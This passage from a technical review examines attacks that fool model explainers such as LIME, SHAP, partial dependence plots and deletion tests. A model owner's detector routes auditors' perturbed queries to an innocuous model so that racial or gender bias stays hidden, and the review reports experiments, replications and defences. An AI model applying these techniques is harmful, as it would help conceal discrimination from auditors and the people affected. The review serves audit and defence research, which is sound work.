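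Slack and colleagues' scaffolded classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased model on every held-back case in all three datasets. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) reports the same for COMPAS. The classifiers built to fool SHAP matched the biased model on 80% of cases in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime. When Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the attack, they obtained similar figures for COMPAS (91% to 93%) and German Credit (83%), but 97% to 99% for Communities and Crime. That test set has about 200 communities, too many for chance to explain a gap of more than 20 points. It is therefore uncertain how many decisions change when a classifier is built to fool SHAP on that dataset, and the share may be anything from very small to a quarter.

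Carmichael and Scheirer describe the owner's task as a problem with two goals, high fidelity and an innocent-looking explanation, and note that there is a trade-off between them. The limit on detectors from the previous section shows how steep it is. Since the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to at least 1 − TV, the fidelity formula gives

$$m\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}-\frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{q}.$$

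With LIME's queries, TV is at least 0.98, so the owner can have perfect fidelity while missing only 2% of the queries. For SHAP on COMPAS, the detectors only show that TV is at least 0.64. If that were its true value and *q* were one half, perfect fidelity would mean missing at least 36% of the queries. Lowering fidelity to 90% would allow a miss rate of 16%, and eliminating misses would require lowering it to 82%.

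An owner could reduce *q* by choosing an innocuous model that agrees with the biased one more often. But Slack and colleagues' innocuous models use features unrelated to the sensitive one, and such features can't predict decisions that depend on race alone. To agree more often, an innocuous model would need features that correlate with race, and these would then appear in the explanation.

The owner adjusts this trade-off by changing the detector's cutoff. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied the cutoff on COMPAS. Their results below show the share of real defendants whose cases the biased model decided and the share for whom the explainer ranked race first.

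| Cutoff | SHAP, one synthetic feature: biased model decides | SHAP: race first | LIME, two synthetic features: biased model decides | LIME: race first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | 39% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 28% | 98.9% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 22% | 98.2% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 96.8% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 13% | 95.3% | 1% |

When the model's owner raises the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 to fool SHAP, the model stops using the biased decision procedure for another 18% of defendants, and fidelity falls by about nine points. Race then ranks first for a third as many defendants as before. The trade-off is far better against LIME, where losing about two points of fidelity reduces the share of defendants for whom race ranks first from nearly all to 1%.

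With a single synthetic feature, LIME never ranked race first at any of the five cutoffs, including 0.3, where the biased model decided every real case. The two-feature version gave different results, as expected from the mixing formula, because under the XOR rule LIME gives the harmless features weak attributions.

The percentages in the SHAP column are less certain than the trend. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's main experiment used the same explainer, the same kind of detector and a cutoff of 0.5, but SHAP ranked race first for 42.6% of defendants, about twice the 22% in the table. Two runs of the same attack can evidently differ by as much as the effect of moving the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.6.

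Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the owner sees only the submitted records and does not know when an audit takes place, so the owner has to use one cutoff for both audits and ordinary business. An owner who did know could use a high cutoff during the audit and a low one afterwards, and would avoid most of the trade-off.

A success rate calculated over all defendants makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because it counts some accurate explanations as deceptions. When a false alarm leads the innocuous model to decide a defendant's case, an explanation that leaves out race is correct. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore also report results for only those defendants whose cases the biased model decided. At a cutoff of 0.7, SHAP ranked race first for 16.7% of them, compared with 13.1% of all defendants.

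## What the experiments on scaffolded classifiers found

The formulas for LIME and SHAP imply that scaffolding can hide race from LIME almost completely, but that SHAP should still expose it in some cases. The experimental results fit both predictions. They also show that the attack's success depends heavily on the detector, and research teams that ran the same attack on SHAP got noticeably different results.

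### The original experiment

Slack and colleagues gave each biased model a single rule. The COMPAS model rates African-American defendants as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The German Credit model uses only gender, and in Carmichael and Scheirer's rebuilt version, it rates men as good customers and women as bad ones. The Communities and Crime model predicts a low crime rate wherever the white share of the population is above average.

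Slack and colleagues' classifiers discriminate as strongly as possible, with a demographic parity ratio of 0. This ratio compares how often two groups receive the favourable decision, and at 0 one group never receives it.

On German Credit, the innocuous model uses the loan rate as a percentage of income, a real column, instead of a synthetic feature. Slack and colleagues explained the scaffolded classifiers' decisions on the held-out tenth of each dataset, about 617 defendants, 199 communities and 100 loan applicants. For each case they ranked the features by attribution and recorded the top three. Without scaffolding, LIME and SHAP both ranked a biased model's sensitive feature first. The table shows how often scaffolding changed that.

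| Dataset | Innocuous model uses | LIME: harmless feature first | SHAP: sensitive feature not first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | one synthetic feature | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | two synthetic features | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | one synthetic feature | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | two synthetic features | nearly all | 71% |
| German Credit | loan rate | 91% | 85% |

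The attack almost always fooled LIME. When the innocuous model used two synthetic features, LIME ranked them first and second in nearly every case, and the sensitive feature came third about as often as any unrelated column. Slack and colleagues repeated the COMPAS test in 2021 and reported that the attack succeeded for every defendant, with one synthetic feature and with two. On German Credit, LIME ranked the loan rate first for 91 of the 100 applicants, and the original paper does not explain the other nine.

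According to the paper's introduction, neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case. The SHAP results do not support this, since with two synthetic features SHAP still ranked race first for about 200 of the 617 defendants. An auditor who explained five of those 617 decisions, chosen at random, would have an 86% chance of seeing race ranked first at least once. With one synthetic feature, the chance would be 58% for five decisions and 97% for 20. To pass even a small SHAP audit, an owner would need to keep race out of first place in well over 84% of explanations, unless the auditor dismissed a few exceptions as noise.

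Slack and colleagues conclude that LIME is more vulnerable than SHAP. The German Credit results are weak evidence for this, since the gap is only six applicants and could be due to chance. On Communities and Crime with one synthetic feature, there is no gap. The difference is clear on COMPAS and in the versions with two synthetic features. Fidelity also differs clearly, since only the attack on SHAP reduced it in their experiments.

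### How accurate the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained many detectors of different quality on COMPAS and built a scaffolded classifier with each. They measured the detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the detector's task is to find perturbed inputs, precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are perturbed, and recall is the share of perturbed inputs that it flags:

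$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

They then plotted the share of defendants for whom race ranked first against the detector's F1 score. With poor detectors, both explainers found race. LIME continued to find it until the score passed about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45 and got worse gradually, but it missed race completely only when the detector was very accurate.

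The mixing formulas suggest why the curves have different shapes. LIME uses thousands of perturbed inputs for each defendant, so a detector that misses at random misses about the same share of them for every defendant. Race therefore stops being the top-ranked feature for all defendants at nearly the same level of detector performance. For SHAP, that level depends on whether the biased and innocuous models make the same prediction for the defendant, so as detectors improve, SHAP stops ranking race first for some defendants before others.

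The F1 scores are hard to apply elsewhere because detectors with the same score can behave very differently. Suppose that real and perturbed inputs are equally common. A detector that catches every perturbed input but mistakes half of the real ones for perturbed has an F1 of 0.8. So does a detector that catches only two thirds of the perturbed inputs but never mistakes a real one. With the first, the owner would get through an audit but lose many of the biased decisions. With the second, the owner would keep all of those decisions, but much more of the bias would show in the explanations.

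F1 also depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains, which Slack and colleagues do not state. Guessing by coin toss gives an F1 of 0.5 when the two kinds are equally common, but 0.17 when one input in ten is perturbed. The onset at 0.45 for SHAP and the drop at 0.8 for LIME therefore don't show which attack needs the better detector.

### Other settings and other explainers

Slack and colleagues tested on COMPAS whether an auditor could escape the attack by changing LIME's settings. They varied the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight of a perturbed input falls with distance, from 0.15√*d* to 0.95√*d*, where *d* is the number of features and 0.75√*d* is the default. The attack worked equally well at every width. It also worked when they replaced the usual straight-line distance with the sum of the differences in each feature.

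Both changes affect only the weights. LIME still sends the same perturbed inputs, so the detector still recognises them and the innocuous model supplies the outputs. No choice of weights is likely to help against an accurate detector.

The attack worked equally well against SHAP whether the auditor's background sample had five, ten or 15 cluster centres, and it worked better when she used a background of zeros. All of these backgrounds are artificial, so the results don't show how well the attack works if she fills in absent features from real people's records.

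Switching to another explainer made a much larger difference. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and classifiers built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. This is probably because the two explainers generate different queries. A detector trained on LIME's noise can rely on impossible values such as fractional ages. SHAP's queries contain few of these, so the detector passes the queries to the biased model. A detector trained against SHAP has to learn which values occur together, and LIME's noise also disrupts some of those combinations.

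An auditor who runs both explainers would therefore catch an owner who had prepared only for LIME. But preparing for both looks easy. The owner could keep two detectors and use the innocuous model whenever either flags an input. The pair would catch at least as many of each explainer's queries as the detector built for that explainer. With the false-alarm rates that Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured on COMPAS, it would mistake at most 22% of real defendants for perturbed inputs. Slack and colleagues report no test of such a combination, but their transfer result gives an auditor little reason to expect that running both explainers would catch an owner who used one.

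### Replications

The table compares the original fidelity figures with the averages that Carmichael and Scheirer obtained when they rebuilt the attack.

| Built to fool | Dataset | Fidelity in the original | Rebuilt, one harmless feature | Rebuilt, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME | German Credit | 100% | 100% | not tested |
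| SHAP | COMPAS | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 75% | 97% | 99% |
| SHAP | German Credit | 80% | 83% | not tested |

Carmichael and Scheirer do not explain the large gap on Communities and Crime. They used a background of 20 cluster centres, twice as many as in the original experiment. This could have made the queries easier to recognise, although Slack and colleagues saw no effect on COMPAS when they changed the number of centres at test time.

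By the fidelity formula, a fidelity of 75% implies that the original detector rejected about half of the real communities, while the rebuilt one rejected only 2% to 6%. If the 75% also applies to the original version with two synthetic features, the original detector was probably less accurate overall, and the rebuilt figures are a better guide to what a competent owner could achieve on this dataset. A stricter cutoff could explain the extra rejections, but it should also have left very few misses, and SHAP would then hardly ever have ranked the white share first. In that version, SHAP ranked it first for 29% of communities.

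Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how much the attack damaged the explanations, by correlating each explainer's ranking with the features the model used. With two synthetic features on COMPAS, the attack lowered LIME's score from 0.31 to 0.10 but SHAP's only from 0.29 to 0.24. On Communities and Crime, SHAP's score fell from 0.08 to 0.07. This small drop is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because SHAP's score was already close to zero without the attack.

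How often SHAP fails on COMPAS remains uncertain. Reported success rates for the attack with one synthetic feature range from 57% to 84% of defendants, including the two results of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, even though the conditions were meant to be the same.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) ran the most recent replication in *SHLIME*, as a baseline for an explainer that combines LIME and SHAP. They used COMPAS and mostly the original code, and their results were nearly identical to the published ones. LIME failed sharply above an F1 of about 0.75, and SHAP failed gradually from about 0.5. This confirms that the published code produces the published results, but it can't reveal problems in the design because the replication used the same one.

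### Neural networks and other kinds of data

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tested scaffolding and five other attacks on data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent websites. In these fields, a false explanation could lead a security analyst to dismiss a correct warning. They rate scaffolding as medium in difficulty and say it requires training samples and a detector. They conclude that explanation methods used in security urgently need to resist attacks better. The study extends scaffolding to new subjects, but the inputs are still tables of features.

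Some attacks don't need a detector. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) presents one that requires no access to the underlying data. As Mia and Pritom describe the method, the model first scores candidates on permitted features, then swaps neighbouring scores according to the protected feature. The 2024 paper proves that Shapley values cannot detect the manipulation.

In *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) change the model itself. Their attack on LIME, called Makrut, exploits the difference between soft labels (the probabilities a classifier calculates) and hard labels (its final decisions). A lender's model makes the same decision whether it gives refusal a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. But LIME usually fits its linear formula to the probabilities, so the model's owner can change the explanation without changing the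 decision.

Makrut does this by further training. According to Mia and Pritom, the training objective combines two penalties:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_2\sum L_{\text{LIME}}.$$

The first penalty rises when the model misclassifies cases, and the second rises when LIME's explanations differ from the one the attacker wants. The two λ values set the relative importance of the penalties. Hegde and colleagues used the attack to hide the decisive features of an unfair model. They also used it to make LIME's explanations uninformative for an entire model. In a third version, a trigger pattern in the input produced an explanation chosen by the attacker.

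An auditor who inspected a Makrut model's code would find one ordinary network, with no detector or second model. But the attack needs an explainer that has access to probabilities, whereas scaffolding fools LIME even though Slack and colleagues' classifiers return only a decision. If the lender in the running example discloses only approvals and refusals, Makrut can't exploit the gap between probabilities and decisions, provided that the extra training also leaves decisions on perturbed inputs unchanged.

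*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for any classifier, someone can construct another with the same training, validation and test error but arbitrarily manipulated explanations. Experiments with several explanation methods, model architectures and datasets confirmed this. A classifier's good test accuracy is therefore no evidence that its explanations have not been manipulated.

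For images, the attack most like scaffolding is the backdoor attack. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, trained networks that give correct predictions and normal explanations until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then give a prediction and an explanation that the attacker has chosen. The attacker has to put this pattern into the input, whereas in scaffolding the auditor's own perturbations trigger the switch to the innocuous model.

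None of these works tests a scaffolded classifier against LIME or SHAP on text or photographs. The owner could probably fool LIME easily on photographs, since a detector should have little trouble recognising the patches that LIME greys out. Text could be harder, because a long message with one or two words missing may still look like something a person wrote. The detector would then have to treat it as real or risk flagging real messages as perturbed.

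### Differences from a real lender's model

A real lender is unlikely to use a model that decides by gender alone. It would train one on income, debts and repayment history, and gender might change the decision only in close cases. The innocuous model could then be almost the same model without gender, and the two would agree on most applicants. If the detector mistook 20% of real applicants for perturbed inputs, and the two models disagreed on 10% of those, 2% of decisions would change, compared with about 10% in the experiments with synthetic features. Gender would also have a smaller attribution to begin with. A moderate bias is therefore probably easier to hide than the extreme ones in the LIME and SHAP experiments, which didn't test moderate biases.

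The harmless features are also unrealistic. If an explanation showed that credit decisions depended on a column of random zeros and ones, an auditor would object to the model even though it didn't appear to discriminate. The real column used in German Credit is only slightly more plausible. In Carmichael and Scheirer's version, the innocuous model approves applicants whose loan repayments take up an above-average share of their income, so a heavier burden counts in their favour. An auditor who checked the direction of the effect would probably ask why. To fool an auditor, the model's owner needs an explanation that is believable as well as free of gender, and counting how often gender ranks first doesn't measure believability.

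A bank would also have far more data than these experiments used. Carmichael and Scheirer's detector may have done poorly against SHAP on German Credit because many of SHAP's queries look real, and then more data would help the bank little. Or a random forest may be unable to learn the links among 25 features from only 1,000 people. A bank with several hundred thousand past applications could find out which is true, without contacting the auditor, by training a detector on larger and larger samples until its accuracy stopped rising.

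## Partial dependence plots and deletion tests under the same attack

Many tools besides LIME and SHAP submit inputs that a detector can recognise. Xin and colleagues adapted the attack to partial dependence plots, which some insurance regulators expect to see when they review a pricing model. Deletion tests are vulnerable to the same attack, so an auditor can't safely use one to check an explanation from LIME or SHAP.

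### How a partial dependence plot works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an insurer's model treats drivers differently by age. She writes an age of 19 into every record she has, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs. She does the same for every other age and joins the averages into a line. For feature *j*, a chosen value *t* and *n* records, each point on the line is

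$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h\bigl(t,\,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr),$$

where the second argument is record *i* without feature *j*. A flat line suggests that age makes no difference to the average prediction.

SHAP also makes these queries. If its background sample consists of the same *n* records, the height of the line at a driver's own age equals SHAP's payoff for the coalition that contains only age. The queries also share SHAP's weakness, since some of them pair a young age with decades of driving history, as Huang and Hooker note in *When AI Transparency Backfires*.

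### How the owner flattens the line

The attack uses the insurer's original model *f*, a detector, and a rule for answering the inputs that the detector recognises as off-distribution. Xin and colleagues split each point of the resulting plot into two parts:

$$\mathrm{PD}(t)=(1-\lambda)\,\rho+\lambda\,\gamma.$$

Here λ is the share of perturbed inputs that the detector recognises at the value *t*, ρ is the average output of *f* on the rest, and γ is the output that the owner assigns to the recognised ones. All three can change with *t*. Since 1 − λ is the share of misses, this is the mixing formula for LIME applied to an average. The owner picks a target height PD* and solves for γ:

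$$\gamma=\frac{\mathrm{PD}^{*}-(1-\lambda)\,\rho}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the model predicts the probability of a claim, and the owner wants a flat line at 0.20. At age 19, the detector recognises 60% of the perturbed inputs, and *f* returns 0.30 on average for the other 40%. The owner then needs to return γ = (0.20 − 0.12)/0.6 ≈ 0.13 for the recognised inputs. An innocuous model that ignored age and always returned 0.20 would leave the line at 0.24, because the unrecognised inputs would still raise the average. The value needed differs by age, so unlike ψ in the attack on LIME and SHAP, the rule for recognised inputs uses the sensitive feature.

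If the detector recognises only 10% of the inputs, the same target needs γ = (0.20 − 0.27)/0.1 = −0.7, which is impossible for a probability. To lower the line from ρ to PD*, the owner needs

$$\lambda\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mathrm{PD}^{*}}{\rho},$$

which is one third in this example. Raising the line has a similar limit for a probability, but not for a predicted number of claims, which has no fixed maximum. Xin and colleagues list outputs outside the permitted range among the limitations of their method.

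A feature that is only weakly related to the others is harder to hide, because changing its value in a record rarely produces an odd combination. If age were independent of the other features, records with the age changed to 19 would look exactly like those of real 19-year-olds. The detector would flag the same share of each group, and the model's average output would be the same for both. The owner could then flatten the plot only by giving real drivers of every age the same average prediction. Xin and colleagues therefore assume that the target feature is not independent of the rest, though in their simulation many weak correlations were enough for the attack to work.

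### Results for car insurance and COMPAS

Xin and colleagues tested the attack on 99,918 French motor-insurance records. Their original model predicted the number of claims from 14 features. They tried to make the plots for the driver's age and the vehicle's value flat at the average prediction. To manipulate both plots with one model, they added a second classifier that predicts which feature the auditor has replaced, so the model can return the γ calculated for that feature.

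They calculated γ on four fifths of the records and drew the plots from the remaining fifth. The attack still visibly flattened both plots, so an auditor who brought her own records of similar drivers would probably see flattened plots too. They report that the model kept almost all of its original predictions.

The test was repeated on 5,855 COMPAS records, with a neural network that predicted reoffending within two years. Before the attack, the partial dependence plots showed lower predicted risk for older defendants and for Asian and Native American defendants. Afterwards, the plots for age and race were both nearly flat. The strongest correlation between age and any other feature was only −0.58 in the COMPAS data, compared with 0.92 in the insurance data.

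The COMPAS result also extends the evidence to more realistic models. Slack and colleagues' biased models based each decision on a single sensitive feature, whereas this network used race and age along with criminal history and other information. But a partial dependence plot averages over many people, so the result doesn't show how well the same network would fool LIME or SHAP when they explain the prediction for one defendant.

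The owner again has to trade concealment against retained predictions. Xin and colleagues varied the detector's cutoff and recorded the share of held-out records for which the model kept its original prediction. They measured the attack's accuracy as

$$1-\frac{\lVert \mathrm{PD}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{PD}^{*}\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{PD}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{PD}^{*}\rVert},$$

where the double bars measure the distance between two lines. A score of 1 means that the new plot matches the target, and 0 means that it is as far from the target as the old one. In general, the more inputs the detector flagged, the closer the plot came to the target and the fewer original predictions survived.

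The plot for age in the insurance data was an exception: over part of the range, accuracy improved when the detector flagged fewer inputs. Xin and colleagues attribute this to the small role of age in that model. The definition of accuracy supports their explanation, because when the original line is nearly flat, the denominator is small and a minor error in the new line lowers the score a lot.

An auditor can sometimes see the manipulation by plotting individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show one line per person instead of the average. At any given age, the model returns the same γ for every recognised input, so many people's curves follow the same line, leaving it only near ages that fit their records. On COMPAS, Xin and colleagues found that the ICE curves looked clearly abnormal after the attack, but only when they drew all of them. Curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles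 revealed much less. They also warn that an owner might be able to make the pattern harder to see by varying the outputs.

The manipulation also affected permutation importance, which it did not target. This tool shuffles one feature's values across the records and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. After the attack on the simulated data, the useless feature scored much higher than before, and the useful feature that the attack was meant to hide scored lower than equally useful features. Xin and colleagues think an owner could use the method to hide a sensitive feature from permutation importance, although aiming for a particular score would be harder.

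An owner can also manipulate a partial dependence plot without changing the model. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2023), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, did this by altering the records over which the plot averages. An auditor could avoid this by using her own records, but that would not protect her from a model that detects perturbed inputs.

### A deletion test that favours the false explanation

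An auditor who distrusts an explanation might test it by deletion. In the earlier three-feature example, the biased model *f* uses only race and the innocuous model ψ uses only the harmless feature *u*. The auditor replaces features with 0, so a perfect detector recognises every altered input.

The model's decision for the person (1, 1, 1) depends on race alone. The table gives the model's outputs for this person at the start and after each removal, with the area under the curve in brackets (lower is better).

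| Order of removal | Biased model alone | Scaffolded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| race, third feature, *u* | 1, 0, 0, 0 (0.17) | 1, 1, 1, 0 (0.83) |
| *u*, third feature, race | 1, 1, 1, 0 (0.83) | 1, 0, 0, 0 (0.17) |

The deletion test correctly gives the ranking with race first the better score when it is run on the biased model alone. The scores are reversed for the scaffolded classifier, so the test would seem to confirm SHAP's explanation of this person, which attributed everything to *u*.

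The reversal follows from a general formula. With a perfect detector, *f* produces only the first output on the curve and ψ produces the others. For *d* features, the area is therefore

$$\mathrm{AUC}(e)=\mathrm{AUC}(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{2d}.$$

The last term is the same for every ranking, so it can't change which ranking scores best. If the auditor uses a real person's record as the baseline instead of zeros, *f* also produces the final output, but this only adds another constant. As long as the detector recognises all the inputs in between, the test ranks explanations exactly as it would if ψ were the whole model, so a good score shows that an explanation describes ψ accurately.

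An auditor has a better chance of noticing the attack if the detector misses some perturbed inputs. The hardest to recognise are those from the first steps of a deletion test, which change only one or two features. If the detector in the example misses only the input with race removed, the outputs for the first ranking become 1, 0, 1, 0. The area is 0.5, so the false ranking still scores better. But the output falls when race is removed and then rises again at the next step, and an auditor who also looked at the curve might ask why.

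An insertion test instead starts from the baseline and restores features in order of claimed importance, so a larger area under the curve counts as better. In the example, restoring *u* first scores 0.83 and restoring it last scores 0.17, so the test again favours the false explanation.

Insertion is probably easier to cheat than deletion, at least on images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how unusual the altered images were for an image classifier at each step of the two tests. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still within it. A detector would have much more trouble recognising images within the normal range as altered.

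### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to run a deletion or insertion test on a scaffolded classifier built to hide discrimination, so the results above are derived from the definitions. The nearest published test is on text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, used a detector to raise the scores of explanations without changing the explanations.

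They used two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the evaluator removes the words an explanation highlights, so it is a single-step deletion test. For example, if a model's confidence that a film review is positive falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Sufficiency compares the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone with its confidence on the full text, much like one step of an insertion test.

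Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish full texts, highlighted words alone, and texts without the highlighted words. For the last two, it also predicted which label the highlighted words supported. Given a full text, the combined model returned the original model's prediction. Otherwise, it returned a confidence in the detector's predicted label of 1 for the highlighted words alone and 0 for the text without them. In the example, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximum for that review.

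The table shows comprehensiveness on a set of film reviews, where each explanation highlighted the top 10% of the words.

| Explanation method | Original model | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The models' F1 score on the original reviews stayed at 92.4 in every case. The most important result for an audit is that random explanations, which contain no information about how the model works, scored higher with the detector than any real explanation of the original model. This suggests that an owner could also get a good score for an explanation that leaves out race, although Hsia and colleagues did not try to conceal discrimination.

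The experiment also shows that a detector can work on text. On the film reviews, it identified the type of input and the label correctly 85% of the time for random explanations and 91% to 94% of the time for the others. These figures are for texts with a tenth of the words removed, or with only that tenth left, so they don't show how well a detector would recognise LIME's queries. Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each combination of model and explanation method, so an owner who copied them would need to guess which method the auditor would use.

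### Why a deletion test is not an independent check

If LIME and a deletion test agree about a model without a detector, the auditor has two reasons to trust the explanation. But if a detector recognises both sets of queries, the agreement only shows that both explanations are correct for the innocuous model. Adding a partial dependence plot or permutation importance doesn't change this, because although each tool combines the outputs differently, the outputs on perturbed inputs all come from the part of the model that the owner built for such inputs.

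Explainers and tests can agree too easily even when the model's owner is not cheating. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), as cited in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), warns that some tests resemble the explainer's own procedure so closely that they mainly measure the similarity between the two.

Picard and colleagues prove a simple case of this, in which the model is linear and the deletion test replaces features with zero. Removing a feature then lowers the output by the feature's value times its weight, so the best order of removal is by that product. Occlusion, an explanation method that covers one part of an input at a time and records the change in output, calculates the same product if it also replaces features with zero. It therefore gets the best possible score. When the test adds random noise instead, other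 methods score best, even though the model is the same.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion tests look only at outputs, so they don't check whether the model processes perturbed inputs in the same way as the inputs behind its real decisions. That paper is about a single network whose internal computation can change when someone alters an image. A scaffolded classifier is a more extreme case, since a separate model produces the output for perturbed inputs.

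A deletion test that replaces features with ordinary values, as SHAP does, might get past a detector trained only on LIME's noise, and so catch an owner who prepared only for LIME. But Xin and colleagues trained their detector on independently drawn records, without using the partial dependence plot's own queries. Such a detector could plausibly recognise inputs from several tools, including some the owner had not prepared for. Nobody seems to have tested how far this works.

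The auditor also has to run the test herself. According to *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), the evaluator must choose at least three settings for measures of this type, and can manipulate the score through those choices. An owner who supplied the test results could therefore improve them without a detector.

### The objection without a dishonest owner

Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on inputs with features removed, the cause may be either the lost information or the strangeness of the inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument too weak for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed the output and so the cause is not in doubt.

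Their own objection is that a model learns from data how to treat ordinary inputs, but its behaviour on off-distribution inputs depends much more on accidents of training, such as the random numbers from which training started. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned, not those random numbers.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the test replaces it with a mask symbol. Every input then becomes the same symbol, which never appeared in the training data. The measured importance of every word therefore depends on the model's output for that symbol, which the training data did not influence.

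Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a copy of each training text with most of its words removed but the correct label kept, so that the model learns to handle incomplete texts. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. When words were removed at random, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

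Retraining also changed the scores of explanations considerably. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. The task and the search were the same, so much of the first score probably came from the ordinary models' erratic behaviour on incomplete texts. Scaffolding also exploits how a model behaves on such inputs, but the model's owner chooses that behaviour instead of leaving it to chance.

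Later work has tried several other remedies. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) gives a short summary:

- ROAR, the method that Hooker and colleagues proposed, retrains the model on inputs without the important features.
- ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values. Its developers had found that the shape of a removed region can itself reveal the class of an image.
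- F-Fidelity and GOAR are more recent attempts to make the tests less sensitive to off-distribution inputs.

Retraining doesn't help an auditor who has only black-box access. She can't retrain the owner's model, and an owner who uses a detector has no reason to retrain it properly for her. If she trains her own model, she learns about that model instead. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with EVAL-X, which judges explanations using a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. They chose ten words from each film review that were typical of the label the original model had predicted. EVAL-X's model recovered the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. That was close enough to pass, although the words were chosen without any information about how the original model reached its prediction.

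Better replacement values are more promising because the auditor controls them. Picard and colleagues tested common replacements for image regions, such as a constant colour, blur-like averages and noise, and found that none removed the information without making the image look unusual. They propose a replacement that depends on the network's internal activations, which an auditor with only query access can't see.

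For text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite the selected words, and a standard detection method classified the results as in-distribution. This would make scaffolding harder, because the owner's detector would have fewer signs of perturbation to detect. However, Sarpong and Commey note that realistic replacements require an additional model, which needs validation too.

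## Explainers that query the model with realistic inputs

The owner's detector works because LIME and SHAP query the model with inputs that don't look like real cases. The auditor chooses those inputs, so she can try to make them more realistic. Several research teams have built explainers that learn how feature values occur together and draw perturbed inputs that follow those patterns. As the distribution of queries approaches that of real inputs, the total variation distance between them shrinks, which lowers the best accuracy any detector can reach. Combining existing explainers doesn't have this effect, because the queries stay the same. Chauhan and colleagues, who multiply LIME's attributions by SHAP's, did not test the result against a detector built for both.

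### A generative network for LIME

Saito and colleagues' method, CTGAN-LIME, replaces LIME's randomly perturbed inputs with records from a generative adversarial network designed for tables. Such a network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. To explain a decision on an applicant, CTGAN-LIME steers the generator towards her values for the categorical features, so that the artificial records resemble her. It then discards the records that the discriminator rates as unrealistic and fits LIME's linear formula to the model's outputs on the rest.

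The tests covered two kinds of owner. One had trained a detector on LIME's ordinary noise, and the other had a copy of the auditor's generator and trained the detector on records it produced. The table shows how often each explainer ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset | LIME | CTGAN-LIME, owner prepared for LIME | CTGAN-LIME, owner has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.9% | 84% |
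| German Credit | 0% | 61% | 29% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7% | 6% |

On COMPAS, the defence works even against an owner who knows exactly how the auditor generates her inputs. But on German Credit, an owner with the same knowledge can keep gender from ranking first for most applicants. Without the discriminator's filter, gender would rank first for only 17% of German Credit applicants, so discarding the least realistic records helps.

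The result for Communities and Crime looks better if the auditor reads further down the ranking. CTGAN-LIME ranked the white share among the top ten of 100 features for 83% of communities, even when the owner had the generator. LIME did so for 9%, about what chance would give. But many features in that dataset are closely related to the white share, so it might reach the top ten even for a model that ignores it. Saito and colleagues don't report how often that would happen, and an auditor would need that figure before treating a place in the top ten as evidence that the model uses the white share.

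### Three data generators

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared three ways of generating realistic records:

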